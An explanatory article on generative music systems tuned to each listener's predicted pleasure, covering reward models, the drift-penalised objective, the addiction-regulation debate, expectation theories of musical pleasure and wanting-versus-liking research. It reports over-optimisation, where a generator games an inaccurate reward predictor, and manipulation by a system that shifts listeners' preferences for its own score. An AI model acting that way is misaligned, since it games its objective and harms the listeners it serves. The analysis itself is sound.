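# Risks of Media Generated to Maximise Each Listener's Predicted Pleasure

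## What it means to generate media for one listener's predicted pleasure

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of music, video, pictures or text and then makes new examples. Most are designed to produce output that resembles their training material or fits a written request. Developers can also design one to produce what a particular person is likely to enjoy. A second model estimates how much that person would enjoy each piece the generator could make, and the generator shifts towards the pieces with the highest estimates.

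Streaming services have predicted individual taste for years, but they apply the predictions to recordings that people have already made. Generating music from a text description became practical much later. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) dates the change to early 2023, when three research results appeared within months of one another. Since 2025, researchers and commentators have warned that combining personal prediction with fast generation could be addictive. Others think the word "addictive" is misleading. The dispute covers compulsive use, manipulation, the narrowing of taste, and what optimisation target would serve listeners better.

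### Signal, predictor, generator, loop

A system of this kind has four parts. The pleasure signal is whatever measurement its designers take as a sign of enjoyment, such as a rating, a replay, a change in skin conductance or a brain recording. The pleasure predictor is a model that estimates how much one person will enjoy a piece before they hear it. The generator makes the piece. The closed loop connects these parts by measuring the listener's response to what has just played and using it to choose or make what comes next.

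The closest published systems each lack part of this process. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) tuned a Google music generator on listeners' choices, but to their pooled taste rather than to any one person's. *Live Music Models* (Google DeepMind's Lyria Team, 2025) presented generators that play indefinitely and can change course as they play, but a person steers them with text or audio prompts. *BREATH* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) described a system that reads a listener's heart rate and breathing by radar, uses a language model to turn the readings into a musical brief (tempo, style, instruments, mode), and passes the brief to a generator. The system supports a bodily state, such as the transition to sleep, and does not estimate pleasure. The interface in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* does estimate one person's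 pleasure, with the help of brain recordings, but it selects existing songs rather than generating new music.

Joining these pieces looks like ordinary engineering, but how well the result would work depends mostly on the predictor, which can be no better than its signal.

### What each signal picks up

Ratings are the most direct measure of pleasure, because a person who gives a song 80 out of 100 has consulted their own experience. But listeners give the rating after the song ends, so it cannot show which part they enjoyed, and asking them every few seconds would spoil the listening. Comparisons are easier to give. Cideron and colleagues offered users of a public demo two 20-second clips for each prompt and let them award a trophy to one, with no instructions about what to judge. The 300,000 choices they gathered show which clip each user preferred, but not whether either clip was good.

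Listeners provide behavioural data without any effort, and services hold enormous amounts of it. It is usually called engagement, meaning observed use, such as minutes played, skips and returns, whether or not the person enjoyed it. *MuChator* (2026) describes a recommender for the Chinese app Douyin Music whose personal reward comes from a ranking model trained at large scale on user behaviour. Behavioural data doesn't include the reason for the behaviour, so a playlist that runs for eight hours while someone sleeps counts as eight hours of engagement.

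Heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and pupil width can be measured continuously without asking the listener anything. So can some signs of chills, the goosebumps or shivers that come at moments of intense musical pleasure and that laboratories often use as a marker of it. But most of these measures track arousal, which has many causes. Breathing rate alone cannot show whether someone is exercising, delighted or alarmed. In their trials, Wang and colleagues took readings from people at rest and people doing light activity, such as walking in place, and the system responded to faster breathing with faster, more percussive music.

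Brain recordings might measure pleasure more directly than listeners' reports do. *Cortical Patterns of Pleasurable Musical Chills Revealed by High-Density EEG* used electrodes on the scalp and found information about musical pleasure mainly in the theta band, a range of slow brain rhythms, over right prefrontal, temporal and central areas. The chill interface moves the electrodes into the ear, which makes everyday use conceivable, but its designers still had to start with what people reported. Each participant heard three songs of their own choice and three of another participant's, pressed a key at every chill and rated each song afterwards. The designers then trained one of their models to predict the ratings. A predictor built this way misses whatever the ratings miss, and at best it gives the same result sooner and without asking the listener.

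What a person thinks of an evening's listening a week later appears in none of these streams unless somebody asks a week later.

### From choices to a score

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is the usual way to turn choices into a score, and *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) sets it out for music. Each piece receives a number r. The probability that a listener prefers piece A to piece B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Engineers use the term "reward model" for any model, including a pleasure predictor, that learns from human judgements in this way and whose score then trains or steers a generator.

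Early models of this kind have had low accuracy for music. The one in *MusicRL* picked the preferred clip in 60 per cent of 15,000 held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50. When the team judged 156 pairs, they also agreed with the users 60 per cent of the time, whereas an earlier study of text summaries had put human agreement at 73 to 77 per cent. Some of that gap surely reflects differences in taste, which pooling more people's data will not remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) shows why with an example from text. When one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the shared score rates both answers about equally, and neither user gets what they like.

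The remedy is a separate function for each user, which can be learned from little data. For images, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines several ready-made scorers and uses a user's paired choices to learn only how much weight to give each one. The fitted mixtures captured varied tastes better than any single scorer, though the tests began with artificial users whose tastes the researchers had specified. Herremans and Roy wrote in late 2025 that personalisation in music "remains largely unexplored".

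### The objective in symbols

Given a predictor for listener u, the generator's task is to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(p) = E[ rᵤ(x, c) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is a piece of music and c is the context in which the system makes it, such as a prompt, the time of day or whatever has just played. The generator, p, is treated as a probability distribution over the pieces it might make in that context. The predicted pleasure of listener u is rᵤ(x, c), and E is its average over the pieces the generator produces. The reference p₀ is normally the same generator before tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the same pieces. It is zero when the two versions behave identically, and it grows as the tuned version concentrates on pieces the reference would seldom have made. The weight β sets how strongly the formula penalises moving away from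 the reference. Modrzejewski and colleagues give this formula with a single reward for everyone, as do Herremans and Roy. Adding the subscript u is the only change needed to aim it at one person.

The term with β is the drift penalty. The best generator under this objective gives each piece a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp(rᵤ(x, c)/β). If the reference would have made two pieces equally often and one scores two points higher, the tuned generator makes the higher-scoring piece about seven times as often as the other at β = 1 and 55 times as often at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the ratio is nearly 500 million, so the generator effectively never makes the other piece.

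The same arithmetic applies when the two points are a mistake. If the predictor overrates some odd sound, a small β lets that sound dominate the output. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a predicted score so far that it stops tracking what it was meant to predict. *TuneJury* (2026) reports a case in music, where the generator with the higher reward drifted away from a reference set of real music and matched its text prompts less well. A drift penalty limits the damage, but it measures distance from the old generator and has no term for the listener's welfare.

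Retraining a large generator for every listener would be expensive, so a personal system would more likely leave the generator unchanged and steer each output. It could make many candidates and keep the one with the best score. With a diffusion model, which turns random noise into audio step by step, it could adjust the starting noise until the result scores well, though each adjustment requires a full run of the generator.

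### Choosing from a catalogue and making to order

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, contrasted generation with recommendation in a 2025 comment reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. A video feed has to get people to make clips and then work out which clip suits whom, which he calls "a very, very poor optimizer". A neural generator is differentiable, which means developers can compute how a small change in each of its internal numbers would alter the score of its output, then adjust all of them at once to raise that score. He suggests the score could be based on engagement or pupil dilation.

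The system cannot calculate gradients from a listener's pupil response back to the audio, because the response happens in a person. It therefore needs to model the pupil response first, then optimise the audio against that model. Trial and error on live listeners avoids this problem but is far slower. The optimiser's strength depends on the predictor's accuracy, and 60 per cent is low.

Even so, generating media to order differs from choosing it from a catalogue in three ways. A listener who has used up the good matches in a catalogue runs into weaker ones and perhaps stops, but a generator's endless supply removes that stopping point. A generator can also change one feature of a song and keep another, so someone who loves the bass line but dislikes the singer can have the same bass line with a different voice. Errors are probably worse too, because a bad recommendation from a catalogue is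 almost always still a song that people made for human ears, while a generator can produce sounds on which the predictor has no data at all.

A generator can also adapt to a listener more often than a recommender, which chooses once per song. The Lyria Team's Magenta RealTime generates music in two-second chunks, each based on the previous ten seconds of audio and a weighted blend of prompts. New weights take effect from a later chunk, so a feedback loop could intervene at 90 points in three minutes of music. This requires low latency, the delay between an input and the resulting sound, as well as fast generation. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that a system can generate a minute of audio in under a minute and still respond too slowly for live use. Magenta RealTime needs just over a second of computing per chunk on an Nvidia H100 chip.

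Listeners don't rate music every two seconds, so the ninety chances to intervene wouldn't come with ninety useful measurements of pleasure. Only bodily and brain recordings arrive that often, and they are the hardest to interpret as pleasure. Ten seconds of memory is also short for music, where tension can build over several minutes, so another component would have to plan the build-up.

### Engagement, pleasure and approval

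Karpathy's comment suggests both engagement and pupil dilation as things to optimise, but they would lead to different music. A system that maximises minutes played does well with unobtrusive background sound that nobody bothers to turn off. One that maximises momentary pleasure would aim for moments of intense pleasure, and its listener might stop after half an hour, satisfied or worn out. Another possible target is reflective endorsement, a person's considered approval of their own use, given when they are not listening. That could favour a difficult album that someone plays only twice a year but would not want to lose.

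The targets can also differ within a single listener. Wanting, the pull towards a reward, can grow without any growth in liking, the pleasure felt when the reward arrives, so longer listening time is weak evidence of greater pleasure. Pleasure at one in the morning is also weak evidence that the listener will be glad at seven to have stayed up for it. The formula for J works with any of these targets, and whoever chooses the signal determines which one rᵤ measures, regardless of how the product is marketed.

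### The "digital heroin" argument

The most forceful published warning is a position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, write about generated media in general, and their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Real-time generative models shorten the loop between a person's response and the next piece of content to seconds.
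2. Such models will soon tailor their output to the individual on the fly, so that operators can optimise the content itself.
3. Operators have misaligned incentives, such as maximising engagement, and will optimise for those.
4. The combination will drive compulsive consumption on a scale not seen before, with harm to mental health, cognitive development and social stability, and with adolescents among those most at risk.

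For music, the premise about speed already holds. The premise about direct optimisation holds to the extent that the predictors are accurate. The premise about incentives is plausible, but it concerns engagement, so it has little bearing on a system that truly maximised pleasure and even less on one built around later approval. The argument depends mostly on the premise about harm, which Khraishi and colleagues support by analogy, citing clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscience on dopamine-driven feedback. Applying that premise to music would require evidence that listeners keep listening against their own wishes, and that music made to order causes this more often than music from a catalogue.

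The paper calls for strong government oversight, similar to existing controls on addictive substances, particularly for minors. It also asks machine-learning researchers to write design guidelines and work with public health experts. The authors' presentation of the paper to a wider public lists more specific measures: a label for "Designated Addictive Systems", audits, transparency, friction built into the design, and age-based protections. Existing proposals may not cover these products, since most policy proposals against social media addiction do not address AI services, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a related warning about lost skills and addiction.

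Some of the disagreement is over the word "addiction". Robert Mahari, who describes a similar worry in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, points out that definitions of addiction usually require both a recurring behaviour and negative consequences. He finds the recurring behaviour relatively easy to foresee. A researcher writing in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) acknowledges that the science is unsettled and that some prefer the term "problematic use", but says there is strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties.

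Advice from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, conflicts with several of these measures, though it concerns the narrower subject of chatbots and children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises legislators against perpetuating the "addiction" narrative, requiring age checks for all users, relying on warning labels or regulating time limits. It recommends instead that device operating systems offer an opt-in flag for children's accounts. Universal age checks and an opt-in flag would affect adults very differently, so one can accept the warning about minors and still prefer ITIF's approach.

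### Compulsion, manipulation and narrowed taste

"Addictive" tends to absorb every complaint about these systems, and the complaints need different evidence.

Compulsive use is use that continues even though the person wants to stop or cut down, and that harms other parts of their life. Long hours alone do not make use compulsive, so a retired violinist who has music on all day and is glad of it is not a compulsive user.

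Manipulation here means influence that raises the system's score by bypassing the listener's own judgement. The form specific to optimisers works through preference shift, a change in what a person likes that is caused by the system serving them. Preference shift is not always manipulation, since every good radio presenter causes some. It becomes manipulation when the system gains from the change and causes it in a way the listener did not notice and would not have accepted. A system could in principle manipulate someone into broader tastes without any compulsion.

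A person's taste has narrowed when they can enjoy a smaller range of music than before, which is different from listening to a smaller range. Someone who has heard only ambient piano for a year may still be delighted by a brass band on first hearing. Listening logs only record what people have heard, so to detect a change in taste, researchers would have to play people unfamiliar music before and after a period of using the system and compare how much they liked it.

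## Expectation theories of musical pleasure and their tests

A pleasure predictor can learn from ratings without any theory of why music pleases, but its predictions are then less reliable for generated music unlike anything people have rated. A theory that tied pleasure to measurable properties of the notes would help. The theory with the most experimental work behind it concerns expectation. Listeners constantly predict what will come next, and according to this theory, their pleasure depends on how those predictions turn out.

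### From Meyer to predictive processing

The American music theorist Leonard Meyer gave the idea its modern form in *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956). Someone who knows a style has learned what usually follows what. Meyer argued that when a chord leads the listener to expect the home chord and the composer delays it, the listener feels emotion. These expectations come from exposure, so a person raised on different music may not expect the home chord. *Quantifying the evolution of harmony and novelty in western classical music* (2026) recounts that Meyer also held musical style to be inherently probabilistic. Psychologists could later quantify this part of the theory.

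A thwarted expectation could just as easily annoy as please. David Huron addressed this in *Sweet Anticipation* (2006) by dividing the listener's experience into five responses: imagination, tension, prediction, reaction and appraisal. When a ballad singer holds the second-to-last note, listeners imagine the ending and enjoy it in advance, then grow tense as it approaches. When the last chord arrives, they feel good if they predicted it correctly and bad if they didn't. They also react immediately, by reflex, to anything startling as a possible threat, and more slowly appraise what has actually happened. A strange final chord can therefore briefly alarm listeners until they appraise it as harmless, and Huron held that the contrast makes the relief more pleasant.

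Predictive-processing accounts place the same idea in the brain. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes a musical version in which frontal regions send expectations down to the auditory cortex, which sends back the difference between the expected and actual sound. This prediction error counts for more when the prediction was confident, and it rewards the listener for continuing to learn. If that is right, listeners should soon lose interest in an endlessly repeated scale, because they have nothing left to learn from it, and in a string of random notes, because there is no pattern to learn.

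Wilhelm Wundt in the nineteenth century and Daniel Berlyne in the 1970s had proposed a similar idea, that liking rises with complexity up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Support for this in music was patchy. In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), Gold, Pearce and colleagues cite a review that found the curve in only 15 of 57 studies. They blame the different and arbitrary ways in which researchers had measured complexity.

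### Surprise and uncertainty in bits

Information theory offers a less arbitrary measure. The surprise of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the listener gave it beforehand. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The listener's uncertainty before the event is the entropy of the whole prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average surprise the listener should expect.

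Suppose a listener expects one of three chords to come next in a song, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The listener's uncertainty is about 0.88 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three seemed equally likely. The most likely chord would carry 0.3 bits of surprise, the second 2.7 and the least likely 4.3.

If the song always uses the rare chord and the listener keeps replaying it, the chord becomes less surprising. Once its probability has risen to 0.5, its surprise has fallen to 1 bit. Uncertainty rises at first, reaching 1.3 bits at this point if the other two chords keep their relative odds, because the listener now thinks the rare chord is as likely as the other two combined. With more hearings, both quantities fall. At a probability of 0.95, uncertainty is 0.3 bits and surprise is less than 0.1. Over these hearings, the listener goes from confidently expecting the wrong chord,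 to tentatively expecting the right one, to being almost certain of it.

### How a model estimates what a listener expects

Researchers can't measure these probabilities directly, so they estimate them from music the listener has probably heard. The standard tool is IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music), which the psychologist Marcus Pearce developed from 2005.

IDyOM's basic formula for the probability of a note, given in *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions*, divides the number of times the note has followed a given run of notes by the number of times that run has occurred. If a run has occurred 40 times and C followed it 30 times, C has a probability of 0.75. Long runs give specific predictions but seldom recur, so the model combines the counts for runs of many lengths.

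IDyOM also keeps two sets of counts, as Pearce explains in *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* (2018). A long-term model learns from a large collection that stands in for years of exposure to a style. A short-term model starts empty with each piece and learns the patterns that repeat within it. IDyOM then combines the two predictions, giving more weight to the less uncertain one.

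*Cortical and behavioral tracking of rhythm in music* (2025) reports an experiment in which the average melody note, as modelled by IDyOM, had an information content of 3.0 bits in tonal music and 7.0 bits in atonal music. This means the model gave the typical tonal note roughly a one-in-eight chance of coming next, and the typical atonal note less than one in a hundred.

Gold and colleagues report that IDyOM explains up to 83 per cent of the variation in listeners' expectations about pitch, but it does worse on whole excerpts. When the same team compared several versions of the model with 24 people's running judgements of how unexpected some melodies were, the best version explained 13 per cent of the variation. Cheung and colleagues found a difference by musical training when they asked 13 musicians and 12 non-musicians to rate how surprising they found about a thousand chords. When the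 model's estimate of surprise rose by one standard deviation, musicians' ratings rose by 0.53 standard deviations and non-musicians' by 0.32. IDyOM's score for a chord describes how surprising it would be to an idealised listener, and real people are surprised to different degrees.

### Chords: two favoured combinations

*Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) tested surprise and uncertainty together. The researchers applied the model to 80,000 chords from 745 American hits of 1958 to 1991, then played 39 listeners 30 progressions from these songs, each 30 to 38 chords long. They had removed the melody and words, moved everything into C major and given every chord the same 2.4 seconds, played on a synthetic blend of marimba and guitars over a simple repeated rhythm. Listeners moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord.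 When asked afterwards, none of them named any of the songs, which included "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da".

Chords scored well when the listener was fairly sure what was coming and heard something else, or when the listener was unsure and heard an unsurprising chord. A theory of pleasure as learning can explain both results. A confident listener who hears a surprising chord has found something new and knows enough to make sense of it, while an unsure listener who hears a likely chord learns that an uncertain guess was right.

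The later paper by Cheung and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and gave the size of each effect, which makes the picture less symmetrical. On average, surprise lowered pleasantness (by 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of surprise) and so did uncertainty (by 0.14), with a further penalty when the two rose together (0.12). If "sure" and "unsure", "expected" and "surprising" each mean one standard deviation either side of the average, those coefficients predict the following ratings, in standard deviations from the mean:

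| | Expected chord | Surprising chord |
|---|---|---|
| Listener sure | +0.34 | −0.06 |
| Listener unsure | +0.30 | −0.58 |

By this calculation, a chord that surprises a confident listener gives about average pleasure, and the safest choice is to give a confident listener the expected chord. Predicted pleasure is much lower when a chord surprises a listener who was already uncertain. The coefficients describe linear effects and could miss a real peak among the most extreme chords, where the 2019 paper finds its high ratings. But for ordinary chords, a generator that followed the headline finding and placed surprises where listeners were confident would mostly be avoiding the penalty for surprising uncertain listeners.

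The reanalysis also separated learned surprise from acoustic surprise, which is how much a chord clashes with the sounds of the last few seconds still held in short-term memory. Acoustic surprise raised pleasantness by 0.19 standard deviations while learned surprise lowered it, so an instruction to "add surprise" would have to specify which kind. A model that used both predicted the ratings better than a model that used only one.

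### Melodies: the inverted U

Gold and colleagues used melodies rather than chords. In their first study, 43 people rated 55 excerpts of existing music from 1 to 7. Each excerpt was a single melodic line, about 30 seconds long, played by a synthetic flute. Because IDyOM was trained on folk songs and Bach chorales, the team excluded volunteers who named jazz or atonal music among their favourites. They also dropped the 18 per cent of trials in which people recognised the music.

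Liking followed an inverted U for both surprise and uncertainty, and the pattern recurred in a second study with 27 new people and 12 of the excerpts. This was a far better test than most earlier ones because it used one definition of complexity and covered a wide range of it. Still, the curve bends only slightly. In the first study, the full model of surprise accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and a straight downward line accounted for 25.3 per cent. For uncertainty, the two figures were the same to the first decimal place. Most of the variation the model explained came from people liking more surprising tunes less. Gold and colleagues point out that little real music is as simple as a bare scale, so the rising half of the curve had few data points.

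Listeners favoured the same two combinations here, but less strongly. They clearly preferred the least surprising melodies when they were unsure. When they were sure, they liked melodies of low and medium surprise about equally and the most surprising ones least. The test for an interaction between surprise and uncertainty gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

It passed comfortably four years later, when Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, played 50 of the same melodies to 24 new listeners in a brain scanner. The listeners rated their liking with a joystick as they listened. Liking was highest when uncertainty was low and surprise moderate, and when uncertainty was high and surprise low. Liking again followed an inverted U as uncertainty increased, but it declined linearly as surprise increased.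 The team suspects that the loud, chaotic scanner made listeners prefer simpler music.

The results for chords and melodies probably differ partly because the melodies covered a wider range of surprise. In the 2023 experiment, the average surprise of a melody ran from 2.7 to 17.2 bits, against 3.6 to 7.0 for the chord progressions. A "highly surprising" pop chord is therefore much less surprising than the strangest flute tunes, which were liked less even by listeners who had been sure what to expect. When the 2023 team sorted the melodies into just four groups, listeners liked three of them about equally and liked the group that combined uncertainty with high surprise much less. The chord and melody results agree most closely on the low liking for this combination.

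### The dispute over the ventral striatum

The ventral striatum, whose best-known part is the nucleus accumbens, is a region deep in the brain that responds to food, money and many other rewards. Its activity rises when an outcome is better than predicted and falls when it is worse, a pattern called a reward prediction error. If musical surprises please listeners in the same way as an unexpected win, researchers would expect them to produce this pattern in the ventral striatum.

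Two teams reported different results in 2019. Cheung and colleagues found that activity in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex varied with the interaction between surprise and uncertainty, while activity in the nucleus accumbens varied with uncertainty alone. Stefan Koelsch, the senior author, concluded in *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2019) that the accumbens "might not be driving the experience of pleasure per se".

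Shany, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, used real piano music by Philip Glass, Mussorgsky and Ligeti, and had people rather than a model identify the surprises. Twenty trained musicians marked every moment that surprised them, and each moment's score was the number of musicians who marked it. Forty volunteers then heard the pieces in a scanner and rated them afterwards. Surprises could raise reported pleasantness in all three pieces, and could also lower it in the Mussorgsky and the Ligeti. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to surprises in listeners who enjoyed the music more. This difference was statistically reliable for the Glass and the Mussorgsky but not for the Ligeti.

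The 2023 experiment by Gold and colleagues did not settle the matter. In the part of the ventral striatum they had chosen in advance, they looked for effects of liking, of surprise combined with liking, and of surprise combined with uncertainty, and found none that was significant. A cluster of activity overlapping that region did look like a reward prediction error, with more response to surprising melodies people liked and less to surprising melodies they disliked, but it appeared only at a lenient threshold. Another cluster responded to surprise and uncertainty in a pattern that did not match the liking ratings. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that effects this small could be false positives.

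These studies measured different things. Cheung's team looked at single chords, Shany's at dramatic moments in full performances, and Gold's at averages over half a minute of flute music, which could easily blur a brief response. Shany's result also depends on comparing people who loved a piece with people who didn't, so it can't show whether surprises made those listeners happy or whether listeners who were already enjoying themselves found the surprises exciting.

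Electrodes on the scalp track rapid changes in brain activity better than a scanner can. In *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors*, Ueno and Shimada (2024) used them to record 15 people listening to full recordings of eight unfamiliar pieces from six genres, played on real instruments. The participants came from a group already screened for strong sensitivity to musical reward. Fast rhythms over the front of the brain rose with both reported pleasure and the surprise estimated by IDyOM. These rhythms also rise when people win money. The results support a link between surprise and pleasure, though the rhythms could also reflect attention.

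The dispute is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the brain's reward system as a pleasure signal, because the region most often credited with musical pleasure did not follow surprise and uncertainty as listeners' ratings did.

### How much liking remains unexplained

Gold's models explain between 19 and 50 per cent of the variation in liking across the two papers, but part of that comes from giving each listener a personal baseline, which accounts for some people rating everything highly. The curves that Gold and colleagues fitted to one listener at a time in 2019 give a better figure for a personal system. Surprise explained on average 12 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings in the first study and 24 per cent in the second. Individual figures ranged from almost nothing to 54 per cent, and 12 of the 43 people in the first study had curves with no downward bend.

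Explaining twelve per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If scores are normally distributed, such a predictor would pick the better-liked of two random melodies about 61 times in 100. That is close to the 60 per cent accuracy of Cideron and colleagues' reward model on pairs of generated clips. But the 61 per cent figure overstates the theory's predictive power, because the curves were fitted to the same ratings they explain.

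Some of the rest must come from what these experiments removed, including voices, words, production and the memory of where one first heard a song. Some also comes from context. *The musical brain, volume II* (Fritz, Belfi and colleagues, 2024) summarises an online experiment by Albury and others in which people rated the same melodies differently depending on which other melodies they heard alongside them. Order within a piece matters too. In *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression* (2024), a predictable ending felt more pleasant and more beautiful after predictable chords than after surprising, uncertain ones, though a model that predicts only one chord ahead would not distinguish between the two endings.

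### Newer models and wider tests

Since 2025, researchers have done more to improve the tools for measuring surprise than to repeat the main experiments. IDyOM reads notes from a score, which makes it awkward to use with generators that produce audio. *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio* (2025) instead trained a network to predict the next moment of a compressed audio signal and measured surprise as the improbability of what followed. The values fell when music repeated, as IDyOM's do, and helped to predict listeners' brain responses to songs. This matters more for a personal generator than another chord study would, because it allows a system to score its own output for surprise as it plays. IDyOM remains in use, with a new Python version, *GraphIDyOM* (2026), and there are now enough competing models that researchers have built a shared set of tests for them, *MEX* (2026).

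Research on rhythm gives the inverted U some independent support. In *Body maps of the sensation of musical groove* (2025), music with a moderately regular pulse gave people the most pleasure and the strongest urge to move, though the shape of the curve changed with the genre. *4/4 and more, rhythmic complexity more strongly predicts groove in common meters* (2025) found that the link between complexity and groove was stronger in metres that listeners meet often. A theory of learned expectation would predict this, since a complex rhythm can only depart from a listener's expectations if the listener already knows the underlying pattern.

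Findings conflict on which listeners prefer complex music. *Music and awe* (2026) describes an experiment on single chords in which non-musicians liked simple harmony best and musicians preferred something more complex. In Gold's first melody study, the more musically sophisticated listeners, if anything, leaned towards the less surprising tunes, and their preferences were sharper. A system would do better to check with the listener than to assume that trained listeners want more complex music.

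### Wear-out and familiarity

If pleasure depends on what a listener expects, no arrangement of notes can remain the most pleasurable forever. A chord that pleases because it is rare stops being rare to someone who hears it daily. Likewise, if a system used the same techniques in every song, they would lose their effect as listeners came to expect them.

A system that kept an estimate of each listener's expectations could keep adjusting its music to them. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) outlines the kind of model this would need, with separate parts for the style, the piece now playing and the wider context. Researchers have to guess at a listener's history, using folk songs or Billboard hits in its place, but a streaming service has much of that history on record. It could train the style part on the songs one person has played and update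 it after each new one, including those the system made itself. Vincent Cheung, who led the 2019 chord study, said at the time that the results could help "even computers in writing music".

The experimental support for this scenario is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In their second study, Gold and colleagues played the same 12 melodies seven times, about 42 minutes of music. Liking fell steadily, so wear-out is real. If shrinking surprise had caused the decline, liking should have fallen least for the strangest melodies, which repetition would have brought closer to the pleasant middle level of surprise, and most for the simplest. Instead, the whole curve of liking against surprise dropped without a significant change in shape. Gold and colleagues attributed the decline to boredom. Knowing exactly what comes next in a tune seems to be different from finding it normal for its style,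 which may be why an old favourite can still surprise a listener at the same chord change every time. The experiment had only 27 listeners and lasted one sitting, so it does not rule out a slow shift in expectations over months.

Repetition can also raise liking. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people come to prefer things merely because they have encountered them before, and songs played often on the radio can win listeners over in this way. Gold and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the timing of the repeats. Liking falls when repeats come one after another, but grows when they are spread among other pieces or over hours and days, which gives people time to absorb what they heard and forget some of it.

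So a generator that never played anything twice would avoid boredom but give up the benefit of familiarity. A better optimiser would probably bring a song back after a few days, or keep its chorus and rewrite the verse. An ordinary playlist can space out repeats too, since this needs only a record of what someone has heard and when. Generation adds control over how much of a familiar song changes each time. None of these experiments tested whether listeners would enjoy the altered versions more than hearing the original again.

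## Laboratory evidence that wanting and liking come apart

In the expectation experiments, listeners reported how much they enjoyed the music, but not how strongly they wanted to hear it again. For most rewards, liking and wanting rise and fall together, so people seldom notice the difference. Addiction researchers have spent decades separating the two, mostly using drugs and sugar. Music experiments have used some of the same methods, but their results do not fit the theory neatly.

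### Incentive-sensitisation theory

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of drug addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. This doesn't explain why people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, or to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, or why they often relapse months after completing detoxification. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation in *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993) and reviewed the evidence on it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

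Robinson and Berridge argue that dopamine produces wanting, rather than pleasure as many scientists once thought. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a group of midbrain neurons releases in the nucleus accumbens and nearby areas. In their theory, it makes a reward, and anything that signals the reward, attractive and hard to ignore. In *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), they attribute liking to smaller, more fragile brain systems that do not depend on dopamine. Some of these systems respond to opioids, a family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own equivalents. In rodents, opioid injections into parts of the nucleus accumbens and a few other regions increase the signs of pleasure, as Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025) recount in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*.

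The theory's other main claim is that wanting can become sensitised. When an animal or a person takes an addictive drug repeatedly, with gaps between doses, the dopamine system's reaction to the drug can grow instead of fading. This change can last for years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, the animal or person wants the drug more and more, while the pleasure it gives stays the same or declines.

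Sensitised wanting comes in bursts, usually when a person encounters a cue such as the sight of the drug or a place where they used to take it. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Robinson and Berridge write "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this pull from a considered desire, since a smoker can feel it strongly while sincerely wishing to quit.

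Not everyone is susceptible to sensitisation, and genes, sex, hormones and past stress all affect how easily it happens. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. The theory is meant to explain those people's urges, and it accepts that much drug use has ordinary motives such as enjoyment, company and relief from distress.

### Findings in rats and people

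Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so experimenters can measure liking without relying on what the animal chooses to pursue. Berridge and others destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any reward, but they licked their lips as before when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more pleasure in it.

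Animals can even come to want something that hurts them. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, a region that feeds into the wanting system, whenever the animals came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that they enjoyed the shocks.

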